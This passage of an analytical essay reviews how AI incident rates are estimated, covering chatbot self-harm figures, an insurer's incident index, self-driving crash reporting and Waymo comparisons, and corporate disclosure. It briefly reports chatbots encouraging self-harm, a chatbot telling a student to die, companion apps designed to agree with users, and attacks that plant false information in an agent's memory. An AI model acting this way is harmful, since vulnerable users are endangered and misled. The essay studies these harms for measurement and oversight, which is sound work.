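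Exposure to deepfakes is even harder to estimate. In *AI Incident Monitoring through a Public Health Lens*, Abraham, Chen and colleagues (2026) estimated it from "stars", the bookmarks that programmers give to projects on the code-sharing site GitHub. They added up the stars of eight major open-source projects, halving the value of each star every 24 months, so a project that gained 10,000 stars four years ago would now contribute 2,500. The total measures programmers' interest in free tools, so it could stay flat even if criminals made many more fakes with commercial ones.

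Abraham and colleagues acknowledge these limits and conclude that statistical models alone cannot determine the risk. They propose that experts use the models to judge which of six phases a type of incident has reached, ranging from no known cases to rare and under control. This is a sensible use of weak data, but most of the phases are defined in terms of the number of incidents relative to exposure, so the experts would still need some idea of how much people use the technology.

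### A question in four parts

Mengesha and colleagues try to make the choice of exposure explicit. Their method starts with a question of the form "Among [subjects] that [have an opportunity for harm], how many [risk events] per [timeframe]?"

| Part | Chatbots and self-harm | The hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Subject | Conversations between US users and chatbots | Treatment decisions |
| Opportunity | The user seeks support over suicidal thoughts or self-harm | An AI system makes a recommendation and a clinician responds |
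| Risk event | The chatbot encourages suicidal thoughts or self-harm, or fails to discourage them | The patient suffers harm |
| Timeframe | Calendar year | Calendar year |

The analyst then estimates the harm and the exposure for two periods. The evidence for each estimate falls into one of four tiers. At tier 1, an authoritative source such as a crash registry gives the number directly. At tier 2, the analyst combines several partial sources. If those can't support even a rough estimate, the analyst asks experts for a plausible range (tier 3). If their range spans more than a factor of 100, or they can't agree, the analyst abstains (tier 4). Confidence in the result can be no higher than confidence in the weaker of the two estimates.

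Finally, the changes in exposure and in the harm rate put the question into one of four trajectories:

| Trajectory | Exposure | Harm rate | Suggested response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Escalating | Up | Up | Urgent investigation and possibly regulation |
| Mitigating | Up | Down | Close monitoring, in case safeguards stop working |
| Concentrating | Down | Up | Protection for those still exposed |
| Receding | Down | Down | Continue the current approach |

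The trajectory names can mislead because they do not describe total harm. If exposure triples while the harm rate halves, the trajectory is "Mitigating", even though total harm has risen by 50%. Mengesha and colleagues therefore advise readers to also look at the underlying estimates.

One reason to compare periods is that a constant bias cancels out. If a source always records a tenth of the harms, the growth rate calculated from it is still correct. But this only works if the bias stays the same, and press interest in AI, one source of bias, has changed.

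### The chatbot self-harm estimate

Nobody publishes the number of conversations in which people seek a chatbot's support over self-harm, so Mengesha and colleagues worked at tier 2. ChatGPT had about 140 million weekly users in January 2024, of whom they put 18% in the US. It had roughly 75% of web traffic to the main chatbots, so the estimated number of US weekly users across all of them was

140 million × 0.18 / 0.75 = 34 million.

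The same method gave 243 million users for December 2025. They then assumed that 0.15% of users had a relevant conversation each week, which gives about 51,000 conversations a week at the start and 365,000 at the end. The yearly totals are about 4 million conversations in 2024 and 12 million in 2025.

To estimate the harm, they multiplied these conversations by the share in which ChatGPT's default model gave an undesired response. They put this share at 60% until July 2025, 20% in August and September, and 8% from October. For 2024 this gives 4 million × 0.60 = 2.4 million conversations. For 2025 the share is a weighted average, and the weights below assume that the number of users grew steadily through the year.

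| 2025 | Share of the year's conversations | Undesired responses | Contribution to the annual rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| January–July | 44% | 60% | 0.26 |
| August–September | 20% | 20% | 0.04 |
| October–December | 36% | 8% | 0.03 |
| Year | 100% | | 0.33 |

A third of 12 million is 4 million. The harm rate therefore fell from 0.60 to 0.33, a factor of about 0.56, while exposure tripled. This makes the trajectory "Mitigating". The paper prints the factor as 3/1.7 instead of 1.7/3, but its answer of 0.55 is nearly right.

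The annual figures don't show when the change happened. By these inputs, the rate stayed flat for 19 months and then fell sharply over the next five. Harmful conversations would have risen from about 31,000 a week in January 2024 to roughly 140,000 in July 2025, then dropped to 29,000 by December, close to where they started. Total harm was still higher in 2025 than in 2024. Mengesha and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot detect a rise and fall within one period.

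### What the estimate takes from OpenAI

The 0.15% comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which describes it as an initial estimate that may change materially. This figure cancels out of the harm rate, so the rate depends much more on the shares of undesired responses, which come mainly from the same document.

In one of OpenAI's automated tests, the August version of its GPT-5 model complied with the company's desired behaviour 77% of the time and the October version 91%, close to the 80% and 92% that Mengesha and colleagues used. But OpenAI chose conversations for these tests that were likely to go wrong, and warns that the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic. A response can also fall short of OpenAI's standards without encouraging suicide. The 2.4 million and 4 million are therefore not good estimates of how many conversations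 turned harmful.

The improvement between models could also be exaggerated. According to OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, the company built some related mental health tests around cases that its existing models handled badly. If it chose the self-harm cases in the same way, a newer model that failed just as often overall, but on different cases, would still score better on them.

OpenAI also published a comparison that shows a smaller improvement than the 87% reduction from 60% to 8%. Clinicians who reviewed 630 responses to difficult self-harm conversations found 52% fewer undesired answers from the new GPT-5 than from GPT-4o, an older default model. If the true reduction were 52%, the October rate would be 29%, and the 2025 average would be between 43% and 49%, depending on how much of the improvement had happened by August. The harm rate would still have fallen, but not by nearly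 half.

Some evidence from real use supports a fall. OpenAI estimates that responses that fell short of its self-harm standards became 65% less common in actual traffic as it introduced the new model and other safeguards. The last step in the calculation, from 20% to 8%, is a 60% drop, which looks reasonable if one accepts the company's measurements.

Mengesha and colleagues also had to extend these figures to other companies' chatbots, whose share of use grew from around 20% to 40% over the two years. Google, which has the next largest share, had published nothing comparable by May 2026. If other companies' chatbots handled a third of the conversations in 2025 and had stayed at 60%, the overall rate would have been 42%. Companion apps such as Character.AI are a particular worry because their makers design them to agree with users and they are popular with teenagers, who are involved in most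 of the best-known suicide cases.

A fall in the harm rate is therefore plausible, at least for ChatGPT, but the data do not establish how large it was.

### What the 58.6% means

Mengesha and colleagues tested how easily errors in their estimates could change the trajectory. They allowed each harm estimate to be wrong by a factor of two and each exposure estimate by a factor of 1.5. For instance, they estimated 4 million harmful conversations in 2025 and assumed a 95% chance that the true number was between 2 million and 8 million. They then drew random values for all four estimates many times and classified the trajectory from each draw, treating any change of less than about 5% as flat.

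With their inputs, the formulas give a falling harm rate in about 82.3% of draws and a rising one in 13.5%. The published weights are lower because the method counts only the difference between these shares, about 69%, as classifiable, and then divides it in the original proportions. The published result is 58.6% for "Mitigating", 9.8% for "Escalating" and 31.6% for "Unclassifiable".

The 58.6% is therefore a deliberately cautious score, not the probability that the rate fell, which would be about 82% on the same assumptions. Both figures depend on error factors that Mengesha and colleagues describe as rough estimates. If the harm estimates could be wrong by a factor of three instead of two, the weight on "Mitigating" would drop to about 39%.

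The simulation also treats the errors in harm and exposure as independent, but the harm estimate is the exposure estimate multiplied by the share of undesired responses. If the estimated number of users is too high, both estimates are too high by the same factor and the harm rate doesn't change. The simulation therefore probably overstates how much uncertainty the user count adds to the harm rate. Whether OpenAI's tests resemble real conversations is a more important doubt, and widening the error factors does not resolve it.

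### Cases without an answer

In three other cases, Mengesha and colleagues could not determine a trajectory. One concerned data breaches at large financial companies by attackers using AI. The best available reports, from the telecoms company Verizon, showed breaches at large firms falling from 117 to 50 while breaches across the whole financial sector rose from 927 to 1,300. The size of most breached organisations was unknown, so it isn't clear whether the harm rose or fell. Exposure would be the number of attempted attacks, including failed ones, which no public source counts.

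Wrongful arrests after a facial recognition error could not be classified either. Exposure was probably growing. An estimated 27% of US jurisdictions used the technology in 2024, though the plausible range was 20% to 41%, and even an exact percentage would not show how often police ran a search. The only data on harm were the handful of cases each year that reached the courts or the press.

For deepfake investment scams, the choice of exposure could determine whether the rate rose or fell. Complaints to the FBI about investment fraud of all kinds rose by about half, from about 48,000 in 2024 to 73,000 in 2025. The number of US adults online barely changed, so complaints per person also rose by about half. But if scammers made twice as many attempts, complaints per attempt fell by about a quarter. Mengesha and colleagues think attempts more likely than not grew faster than successful scams,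 but the figures from security companies were too indirect for them to be confident.

The rate of fraud per person shows how much the public suffers from it, and the rate per attempted fraud shows how well people resist it. Nobody can calculate the rate per attempt reliably, because scammers don't report their attempts and many victims never complain. Only about 4,400 of the 2025 complaints mentioned AI, but scammers probably used it far more often.

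### An incident index for insurers

*Underwriting the Agent Economy* gives a much broader estimate, covering generative AI as a whole. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, which has a business interest in making AI insurable, compared an index of incidents with an index of usage. To build each index, the company scaled every data series to equal 1 in 2023, where it had data for that year, and then averaged the series.

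The incident index combines generative AI cases in the AI Incident Database, lawsuits, and disclosures from OpenAI and Anthropic such as content removals and banned accounts. The usage index combines the number of ChatGPT and Gemini users, messages to ChatGPT, the amount of text and other data that models process, and business spending on model access, which has double weight. By 2025 the incident index had reached 3.77 and the usage index 19.26, so their ratio was 0.196, about 80% lower than two years earlier.

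This is not a harm rate. A banned account may mean that the company prevented a harm, and a lawsuit is only an allegation. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* acknowledges that the incident index is a weak measure, and lists biases in nearly every part of it:

- Growing under-reporting in the AI Incident Database would by itself make the ratio fall.
- Companies that spend more on detection find more violations, which pushes the ratio up.
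- Lawsuits depend on lawyers' interest in AI as well as on the amount of harm.
- Newer models process far more text to answer the same question, which inflates usage.

The paper argues that its result is conservative because counting prevented harms inflates the incident index. But counting them inflates the index only if they grew faster than the other incidents, since the index starts at 1 and overcounting by a constant factor doesn't change it.

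The company also recalculated the ratio leaving out each series and each pair of series in turn, and the ratio fell in 44 of the 45 versions. It rose sharply in the version that left out both the AI Incident Database and the lawsuits, at least partly because the remaining disclosures had little data for 2023. The other 44 versions all included at least one of those two sources, so their results are far from independent.

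The change is much smaller in the one comparison where the incidents and the usage come from the same provider. Between 2024 and 2025, OpenAI's moderation figures grew by a factor of 5.1 and messages to ChatGPT by a factor of 5.8, so the ratio of moderation figures to messages fell by about 12%. The true rate of incidents may have fallen further if detection improved.

The index and the self-harm estimate both suggest that harm per use is falling. They are not independent estimates, because both rely partly on OpenAI's disclosures and McGregor co-authored both papers. They also measure different things.

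An insurer would also need to know the size of the losses. *Underwriting the Agent Economy* finds signs that the worst incidents are becoming more costly, from an invented airline refund policy in 2022 to wrongful death lawsuits in 2025. If incidents per use fell by 80% but the average loss became ten times larger, the expected loss per use would double.

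## Checking counts against a fuller record: self-driving cars

Self-driving cars offer a rare chance to compare a count of AI incidents based on news coverage with one based on compulsory reports. Only a few companies operate them, the law requires those companies to report crashes, and the largest fleet's mileage is public. A crash is also much easier to recognise than a biased credit score.

### What companies must report

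Since 2014, California has required companies that test self-driving cars on public roads to report, within ten days, any collision that causes death, injury or property damage, however slight. They must also report their test mileage every year. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles proposed revised rules in April 2025, so anyone using newer data should check which version applied.

National reporting began in 2021, when the US road safety regulator, NHTSA, issued a Standing General Order. The order covers crashes in which the automation was on within 30 seconds of the impact. NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025) replaced the earlier version on 16 June 2025. The table draws on summaries by Mayer Brown (2025), the Automotive Service Association's *Federal government announces less stringent rules for autonomous vehicles* (2025) and FleetOwner's *NHTSA loosens autonomous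 vehicle regulations* (2025).

| | Before 16 June 2025 | Since 16 June 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Smallest crash to report | Any physical contact | $1,000 of property damage, if there is no more serious trigger |
| Deadline for serious crashes | One day | Five days |
| Crash involving several companies | Each company reports it | One report is enough |

The new threshold means that crash counts from before and after the change can't be compared directly. Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger (2026), in *Rise of the machines*, read the reports on 736 crashes from 2021 to 2024 and judged that 78% were too minor for a reasonable person to have told the police. Many of those crashes would not be in the record under the 2025 rule, so the count would fall even if the cars drove the same way. The drop would be smaller than 78%, though, because a light knock to an expensive sensor can easily cost more than $1,000.

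The total still rose. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) found 828 distinct incidents in the federal files for July 2021 to December 2024 and 1,622 for the following 20 months. Use of the cars grew too. Waymo, the former Google self-driving car project, had driven about 50 million miles without a human driver by the end of 2024 and, according to Waymo, 170.7 million by the end of 2025. Because the reporting rule became looser and total mileage more than tripled, the count alone doesn't show whether the cars became safer.

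Mondaq's *NHTSA to propose rule codifying crash reporting requirements for automated driving* reported that the federal order was due to expire in April 2026 and that there was a plan to make it permanent. It is unclear whether NHTSA has adopted the permanent rule, but Jang's files run to August 2026, so companies did not stop reporting in April. In a 2026 filing, NHTSA also treats the 2025 version as the current order.

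Compulsory records still need cleaning. Teoh and colleagues started with 1,692 federal records and had 977 incidents left after removing updates and duplicates. Some duplicates arose because General Motors and its subsidiary Cruise had each reported every Cruise crash. A legal duty to report also doesn't guarantee a full account. In 2024 NHTSA announced a consent order with Cruise, which had failed to report fully on a crash in which one of its cars dragged a pedestrian.

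### The AI Incident Database against California's reports

Abraham and colleagues used California's collision reports to test how much can be learned about self-driving cars from AIID. AIID listed 75 self-driving car incidents between July 2014 and February 2025, with none in 57% of the months. For the later part of that period, they compared AIID's monthly counts with the number of collisions companies reported to California. AIID listed between 0 and 4 incidents a month, while companies reported up to 22 collisions a month.

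The correlation between the monthly AIID count and collisions was 0.123, on a scale where 0 is no linear relationship and 1 is a perfect one, so the AIID count explains about 1.5% of the variation in collisions. Because news coverage takes time, Abraham and colleagues also shifted one series against the other by up to six months in each direction. The highest correlation was 0.199, at a shift of two months, and no shift gave a statistically significant correlation.

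They then used fixed rules to assign each month in each series to one of their six phases of risk, based on the level of incidents and whether it was rising. The two series were in the same phase in 15.3% of months, compared with 9.7% expected by chance, which gives a kappa of only 0.062.

An algorithm that looks for abrupt changes did slightly better. It found five in the California series and three in AIID, and two fell in the same months in both. AIID showed no abrupt change in April 2020, which Abraham and colleagues link to the pandemic, or in August 2023, which they link to Cruise's suspension.

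These are poor results for AIID, but the design made some of the disagreement inevitable. AIID had no incidents in 46 of the months, and the rules put those months in the phase "No Evidenced Occurrence". California had collisions in every month, so it was never in that phase and the two could not agree in those 46 months. Even if they had agreed in all the other months, kappa would have been only 0.40.

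The two series also cover different events. AIID's includes crashes of Teslas that a human was supposed to be supervising, and the death of a pedestrian hit by an Uber test car in Arizona. Neither belongs in California's record of self-driving tests. That record includes many minor scrapes that newspapers would not cover. AIID might track serious crashes quite well and still fail this test, so a comparison limited to injury crashes in California would be fairer.

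Abraham and colleagues also give the period as 85 months, from January 2019 to February 2025, but those dates span only 74 months. The start date is probably wrong, because their other figures fit 85 months. They report that the 46 months without an incident are 54% of the total, which is correct for 85 months, but for 74 the share would be 62%. An 85-month period would have begun in February 2018. Whichever length is correct, the correlation has a margin of error of roughly −0.1 to 0.34 if the months are treated as independent, so a modest relationship is possible but a strong one is very unlikely.

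Abraham and colleagues divided AIID's incidents by the miles driven in California. Between December 2020 and November 2024, the rate seemed to fall while the raw count was flat. They take this as a sign that more driving accounts for the incidents, rather than more danger. That claim is plausible, but the fall is weak evidence for it because it could easily be chance (p = 0.27). Their rules, which mostly used raw counts, still put self-driving cars in the "Rapid Expansion" phase in February 2025, a phase in which, by definition, incidents are growing faster than use.

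To show what experts could do without a formula, Abraham and colleagues used AIID reports to pick three turning points in California: Waymo's first listed collision in February 2016, an injury crash in June 2022 that marked Cruise's arrival, and Cruise's exit after the pedestrian crash of October 2023. These choices are sensible, but people who already know the industry's history would probably make them without AIID. A real test would use a panel that had not seen the California data or followed the news.

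Nobody has a record like California's for checking AIID's counts of chatbot or hiring software incidents. Until someone finds one, monthly changes in those counts deserve little trust, because AIID's monthly changes for self-driving cars matched California's record so poorly. The comparison is weaker evidence about AIID's trends over several years.

### Estimates of Waymo's crash rate

Several groups have estimated how Waymo's driverless cars compare with human drivers. Waymo's researchers published an early comparison in 2024, then a peer-reviewed paper, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only crash rates by crash type to human benchmarks* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025). *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026) gives the results of a study of liability claims by Waymo and the reinsurer Swiss Re. Waymo updates its figures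 online, and Quartz (2026) reported the totals through March 2026.

Teoh and colleagues work for the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research group that car insurers fund. The institute, not Waymo, paid for their study. The study is a preprint that has not yet completed peer review.

| Study | Funding | Driverless miles | Human benchmark | Waymo's result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo researchers, 2024 | Waymo | 7.1 million | Police-reported crashes, adjusted for under-reporting | 55% fewer police-reported crashes, 80% fewer with injuries |
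| Kusano and colleagues, 2025 | Waymo | 56.7 million | Police-reported crashes, by type | Fewer crashes of several types, with the largest drop at intersections |
| Waymo and Swiss Re, 2024 | Waymo and Swiss Re | 25.3 million | Insurance claims, adjusted for postcode | 88% fewer property claims, 92% fewer injury claims |
| Waymo's figures, 2026 | Waymo | Over 220 million | Human drivers on comparable roads | 94% fewer crashes with serious or fatal injuries |
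| Teoh and colleagues, 2026 | IIHS | 50 million | All police-reported crashes in the same urban areas, without freeways | 68% fewer crashes, 81% fewer with injuries |

All five favour Waymo, but the reductions range from 55% to 94%. Much of that spread comes from measuring different things. Waymo's advantage grows with the severity of the crash, from 68% for all crashes and 81% for those with injuries in the IIHS study to 94% for serious injuries in Waymo's figures. Waymo's 2024 paper and the IIHS study measured nearly the same thing and got similar results, with 80% and 81% fewer injury crashes.

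Liability claims, unlike crash counts, depend on who was to blame. A driver who runs into the back of a stopped Waymo has little reason to claim against Waymo. In the IIHS study, Waymo's cars rear-ended others 91% less often than human drivers did, but other drivers rear-ended them only 40% less often. So an 88% reduction in liability claims is compatible with a 68% reduction in crashes.

These estimates are only partly independent. The IIHS researchers did their own analysis, but they took the mileage from Kusano and colleagues and the crashes from reports that Waymo wrote. Two of them had also written a checklist for such studies in 2025 with contributors to the Waymo and Swiss Re papers, so the methods are partly related too. Insurance claims are a more independent source because the injured party starts them, but the mileage again comes from Waymo.

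An error in the mileage would move every result in the same direction, but only a very large one would change the conclusion. For Waymo's crash rate to equal the human rate in the IIHS study, the true mileage would have to be about a third of the published figure.

### Deciding which crashes count

The decision about which crashes to include matters much more. Human drivers don't report every bump to the police, and around half of all US crashes go unreported. For each report, Teoh and colleagues therefore asked whether a reasonable person would have called the police if the car had no costly sensors and no company name on its side. They answered yes, maybe or no, and at least two of the three researchers had to agree on each answer.

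There were 372 reported crashes involving a Waymo with no human driver. The researchers answered yes for 25, maybe for 39 and no for 308, and counted the first two groups. Other choices would have given very different rates:

| Waymo crashes included | Crashes | Per million miles | Compared with human drivers (4.06) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes only | 25 | 0.50 | 88% lower |
| Yes and maybe (the published result) | 64 | 1.28 | 68% lower |
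| Crashes that involved the police (estimate) | 83 | 1.66 | 59% lower |
| Every reported contact | 372 | 7.45 | 83% higher |

The last row is an unfair comparison because it counts every Waymo crash, however minor, but only the human crashes that were reported to police. Someone could use it to argue, misleadingly, that the same federal data show Waymo to be nearly twice as dangerous as human drivers. The third row is a rough check. Across all companies, the federal data mention police involvement for 68% of the crashes with a yes answer, 42% of the maybes and 16% of the noes. Applying those shares to Waymo gives an estimate of 83 crashes with police involvement. Waymo's rate would match the human rate only if the researchers were wrong about 139 of the 308 crashes for which they answered no, or 45%.

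Critics can fairly object that the companies write these reports. Nearly all the reports contained redactions, and some were entirely redacted, although only two of the 738 otherwise eligible crashes had too little information to judge. Jang had a language model read the federal reports and compared its answers with the separate data fields on where each car was damaged. In 26 crashes, the fields indicated that the self-driving car had struck the other vehicle. The model was given only the company's description and identified 7 of these crashes.

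This finding casts doubt on any claim about who hit whom that relies on the descriptions, including the 91% figure for rear-end crashes, which is based on only two Waymo crashes. It matters less for the overall 68% figure, because a crash counts regardless of which car hit the other. Jang's model also classified more crashes as reportable than the IIHS researchers did (26.8% versus 21.6%). If Waymo's 64 crashes increased in the same proportion, to 79, its crash rate would still be 61% below the human rate.

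### Drivers, roads and empty cars

Streetsblog USA's *Report Waymo surpasses the way too low human driver safety bar* (2026) objects to the benchmark because human crash rates include drivers who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. Teoh and colleagues agree that beating this average doesn't make a car "safe", but they defend the average as a measure of how people actually drive. Their data can't show how Waymo compares with a sober, attentive driver. The Swiss Re study also used a stricter benchmark, limited to newer cars with modern driver assistance, and the reductions shrank by only two percentage points, to 86% and 90%.

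A second complaint is that Waymo drives on easier roads. Quartz cites analysts who say its cars keep to urban roads mapped in advance. Teoh and colleagues excluded freeways from both the Waymo and human-driver data because Waymo had no driverless cars there at the time. Even so, nearly half of Waymo's crashes were on roads with a limit of 25 mph or less, compared with 8% of human drivers' crashes. Severe crashes are less likely on slow streets, but these streets also have more junctions, cyclists and parked cars per mile. Without mileage for each type of road, nobody can tell how much this difference helps or hurts Waymo's results in the comparison.

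San Francisco shows how much the choice of area can matter. Waymo's advantage there was only 35%, compared with 76% in Phoenix.

| | Waymo, crashes per million miles | Human drivers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 3.60 | 3.48 | +3% |

Waymo had more crashes per mile in San Francisco than in Phoenix, but the human rate differed more between the two and was about half as high in San Francisco. That rate covers the whole urban area, including Oakland, while Waymo drove mainly in the city itself. If the city's dense streets are more dangerous than the wider region, the benchmark is too low and the 35% understates Waymo's advantage. Waymo's own benchmark for serious-injury crashes fits this explanation, since it is almost four times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix, though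 the company has an obvious interest in a high benchmark. The Phoenix comparison may also flatter Waymo because Arizona's threshold for reporting damage to the police was $300, against $1,000 in California and Texas, so more minor human crashes were counted. The Austin figure is based on two crashes, and with one fewer, Waymo's rate would have been 48% below the human rate instead of 3% above it.

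Injury figures are also biased, because a robotaxi on its way to a pickup has nobody inside to hurt. In the IIHS study, 31 of the 64 Waymos were empty. Jang estimated the effect for all companies' driverless cars, using crashes that involved an airbag deployment, a tow or at least a minor injury. Someone was hurt in 28% of the driverless crashes and 66% of the human ones. For driverless cars with passengers the share was 44%, so empty seats account for about 42% of the gap. Teoh and colleagues reply that having fewer people at risk benefits the public, unless robotaxis add enough traffic to cancel the benefit. That is reasonable for estimating total injuries, but a passenger deciding whether to get in should use the figures for occupied cars.

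The IIHS data contain no deaths, but 50 million miles is too short a distance for that to mean much. Human drivers in the same areas would have about 1.1 fatal crashes over that distance on average, so a fleet exactly as dangerous would have a one-in-three chance of having none. The 94% reduction in Waymo's 2026 figures is more informative because it covers serious injuries as well as deaths, but for the same reason it can't settle whether deaths alone are lower.

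### Companies that publish no mileage

These rates don't apply to other companies, most of which publish little or no mileage data. Jang avoided the problem by studying what kinds of crashes self-driving cars have, which requires no mileage data. If single-vehicle crashes make up 6% of one group's crashes and 12% of another's, the ratio of those shares is 0.5, however far each group drove.

Single-vehicle crashes made up a smaller share of driverless-car crashes than of human crashes in a national sample. The ratio of the two shares was between 0.19 and 0.56, depending on which crashes Jang counted as reportable. The IIHS figures for Waymo imply a ratio of 0.47, within that range. For crashes in which one car turns across another's path, the ratio was 0.23 to 0.46, but under one way of weighting the human crashes, Jang could not rule out that the language model had missed enough of these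 crashes to explain the difference. In rear-end crashes, driverless cars were struck about eight times as often as they struck another vehicle. Jang based this result on the damage fields, so the companies' descriptions did not affect it.

These ratios can't show whether a company's cars are safe. If a fleet had three times as many crashes of every kind, its ratios would be the same. Teoh and colleagues counted 41 police-reportable driverless crashes for Cruise and 64 for Waymo, but without Cruise's mileage they could not tell which company had the higher crash rate. They recommend that NHTSA require every operator to report monthly mileage, broken down by location and by whether a human was supervising. IIHS's *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) warns that the present system can't support continuous monitoring as the fleets grow.

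## Allowing for a few companies that report on themselves

The Waymo estimates rely on Waymo's own crash reports. Evidence about the most capable AI models depends even more on the companies that sell them, because those companies run the models, decide what to monitor and judge what qualifies as an incident. Very few companies do this. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy*, over 80% of deployments depend on three providers of foundation models, the general-purpose models that other companies build products on.

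Incident counts can be misleading when a few companies report on themselves. Companies may withhold incidents for commercial or legal reasons, some may search for them harder than others, and some may define them in ways that suit themselves. With so few companies, a change in one company's practices can also noticeably shift the total.

### One company out of five

Suppose five companies each have 20 incidents in a year. Four report 80% of their incidents, or 16 each, and the fifth reports 10%, or 2. The published total is 4 × 16 + 2 = 66. The next year every company has 20 incidents again, but the fifth now reports 80% as well. The total rises to 80, which is 21% higher, although the harm is the same.

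With 500 companies, the same switch by one of them would hardly matter, unless that company had a large share of the incidents:

| | 5 equal companies | 500 equal companies | 500 companies, one with 40% of incidents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Actual incidents, each year | 100 | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Reports, if one company reports 10% | 66 | 7,986 | 5,200 |
| Reports, if every company reports 80% | 80 | 8,000 | 8,000 |
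| Apparent rise | 21% | 0.2% | 54% |

The last column probably describes the AI industry better than the middle one. Having many companies also doesn't help if they all change how they report at once, for instance because a court ruling has made their lawyers more cautious.

Small groups make anonymity difficult too. If the four franker companies in the example published their own counts, which add up to 64, anyone could subtract them from the official total of 66 and learn that the fifth had reported 2. If a total covers only two companies, each can find the other's count by subtracting its own. *Beyond Predictable Paths* (Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues, 2026), a proposal for reporting attacks on AI agents, recommends categories coarse enough that each holds a reasonable number of reports. That helps, but with five companies the categories may have to be so coarse that readers can't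 tell which kind of incident is increasing.

### Three reasons for the same low number

The fifth company's 2 reports could have very different explanations:

| | Incidents | Noticed by the company | Meet its definition | Reported |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| It hides incidents | 20 | 20 | 20 | 2 |
| It hardly looks for them | 20 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| It defines them narrowly | 20 | 20 | 2 | 2 |

An outsider sees only the last column. The difference matters because hiding incidents and failing to detect them have different remedies. An employee could leak the 18 incidents that the first company hid, but nobody at the second company knows about the 18 it missed.

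Unequal detection also means that a company's reports can rise even as it improves. If a company has 20 incidents and notices 40% of them, it can report 8. If it then improves both its product and its monitoring, it might have only 15 incidents the next year but notice 80% of them, and so report 12. Its reports would rise by half while its incidents fell by a quarter, and a newspaper that ranked companies by their reports would make it look worse.

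How long a company keeps its records can have a similar effect. The EU's AI Act requires logs to be kept for at least six months, but Pustozerova and colleagues warn that this may be too short to recognise an attack built up in small steps, such as gradually planting false information in an agent's memory. A company that kept its logs for two years could find incidents that a company keeping them for the legal minimum could not.

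Knowing who found each incident helps explain why a company reports more of them. If outsiders had already discovered most of the incidents, better monitoring by the company is unlikely to be the reason.

### What companies tell their investors

The best data on corporate disclosure come from filings with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). Companies registered with the SEC must describe the risks a reasonable investor would consider important, and misleading statements can lead to liability. *Whose Risks Count?* compares these filings with the merged list of 9,001 incidents. For 1,901 of the incidents, a company involved had filed reports both before and after.

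Allmendinger and colleagues sorted the incidents and the risks in the filings into the same 24 types, then checked whether the company had disclosed the type of risk behind each incident. In November 2024, for example, Google's Gemini chatbot told a student to die, and changes to Google's search algorithms cut traffic to independent Turkish news sites by 60–80%. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had disclosed the type of risk behind the chatbot incident in its filings, but not the type behind the search changes.

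| | Incidents | Risk type in a filing before or after the incident |
|---|---|---|
| System failures (errors, weak performance, security flaws) | 796 | 67% |
| Social harms (to public information, democracy or the distribution of power) | 169 | 2% |
| All matched incidents | 1,901 | 50% |

Companies themselves reported only 33 of the 1,901 incidents, or fewer than 2%.

To test whether the gap between 67% and 2% arises simply because some companies disclose more than others, the researchers shuffled the risk types among each company's incidents from the same year 1,000 times. If companies disclosed risks without regard to their type, they would have warned of 54% of system failures and 29% of social harms. The real figures were 62% and 1%. The gap was also nearly as wide among the 13 companies that had incidents of both kinds.

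These results are good evidence that filings are a poor source for counting harm to the public, but much weaker evidence that companies are concealing incidents. A company with Alphabet's revenue can honestly conclude that one misleading image in its search results doesn't matter to investors, so the legal definition of an important risk may explain most of the missing incidents. Allmendinger and colleagues caution that a missing risk type doesn't show that a company broke the law.

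The figure of fewer than 2% also covers only what companies told the SEC. After the pedestrian crash of October 2023, Cruise filed a recall with the road safety regulator for the software in all 950 of its cars. A company could also describe an incident on its website without mentioning it to investors. Dividing a count of company reports by 0.02 is therefore not a sound way to estimate the true number of incidents.

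The 67%, on the other hand, is generous, because a general sentence about faulty AI can cover hundreds of different failures. Almost half of the valid matches that the researchers checked relied on a sentence about the company's AI as a whole. In 88% of the 845 cases where a company had already disclosed the relevant risk, the company either left the passage unchanged in its next filing or revised it without saying anything new about that type of risk.

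Coverage has risen quickly. The share of incidents whose risk type never appeared in filings fell from 68% in 2022 to 26% in the first half of 2026. But here too a few companies have a large influence, with five (Alphabet, Meta, Tesla, Amazon and Microsoft) accounting for 76% of the matched incidents. For 2024 to 2026, filings covered 307 of 378 system failures (81%), and 165 of those 307 involved Alphabet. If Alphabet had never added the relevant risks to its filings, coverage could have been as low as 38%, so one company's disclosures can account for much of an apparent change in the industry.

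The most serious limitation is that private companies don't file these reports. OpenAI has more incidents in the merged list than any SEC-registered company except Alphabet. Among the companies left out, TikTok, Anthropic and X have the next most. Of the 9,001 incidents, 6,771 involve no registered company. Malicious use makes up 43% of the full list but only 8% of the incidents matched to a registered company, partly because news reports often don't name the company whose AI a criminal used. The study therefore can't show how openly the main AI developers report incidents, or whether they would disclose more if they had to file with the SEC.

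### Other evidence on disclosure

*Who is Responsible When AI Fails?* (2025) covers some of the missing companies. It examines 202 privacy and ethics incidents from 2023 and 2024 in the AIAAIC database and records who disclosed each one. It finds too little reporting by developers and the organisations that used the systems.

That finding is plausible, but AIAAIC draws mainly on news coverage, so it was likely to contain more failures discovered by journalists than failures disclosed by companies. A failure that a company reported confidentially to a regulator would probably not be in the sample. The researchers acknowledge that failures inside companies are rare or absent in their data because companies seldom disclose them. Their 202 cases also include some without confirmed harm, such as systems under government investigation.

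The Foundation Model Transparency Index measures companies' openness more directly. The latest edition, *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025), scored 13 developers on 100 yes-or-no questions about what they publish. The average score was 41, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored highest, at 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14 each.

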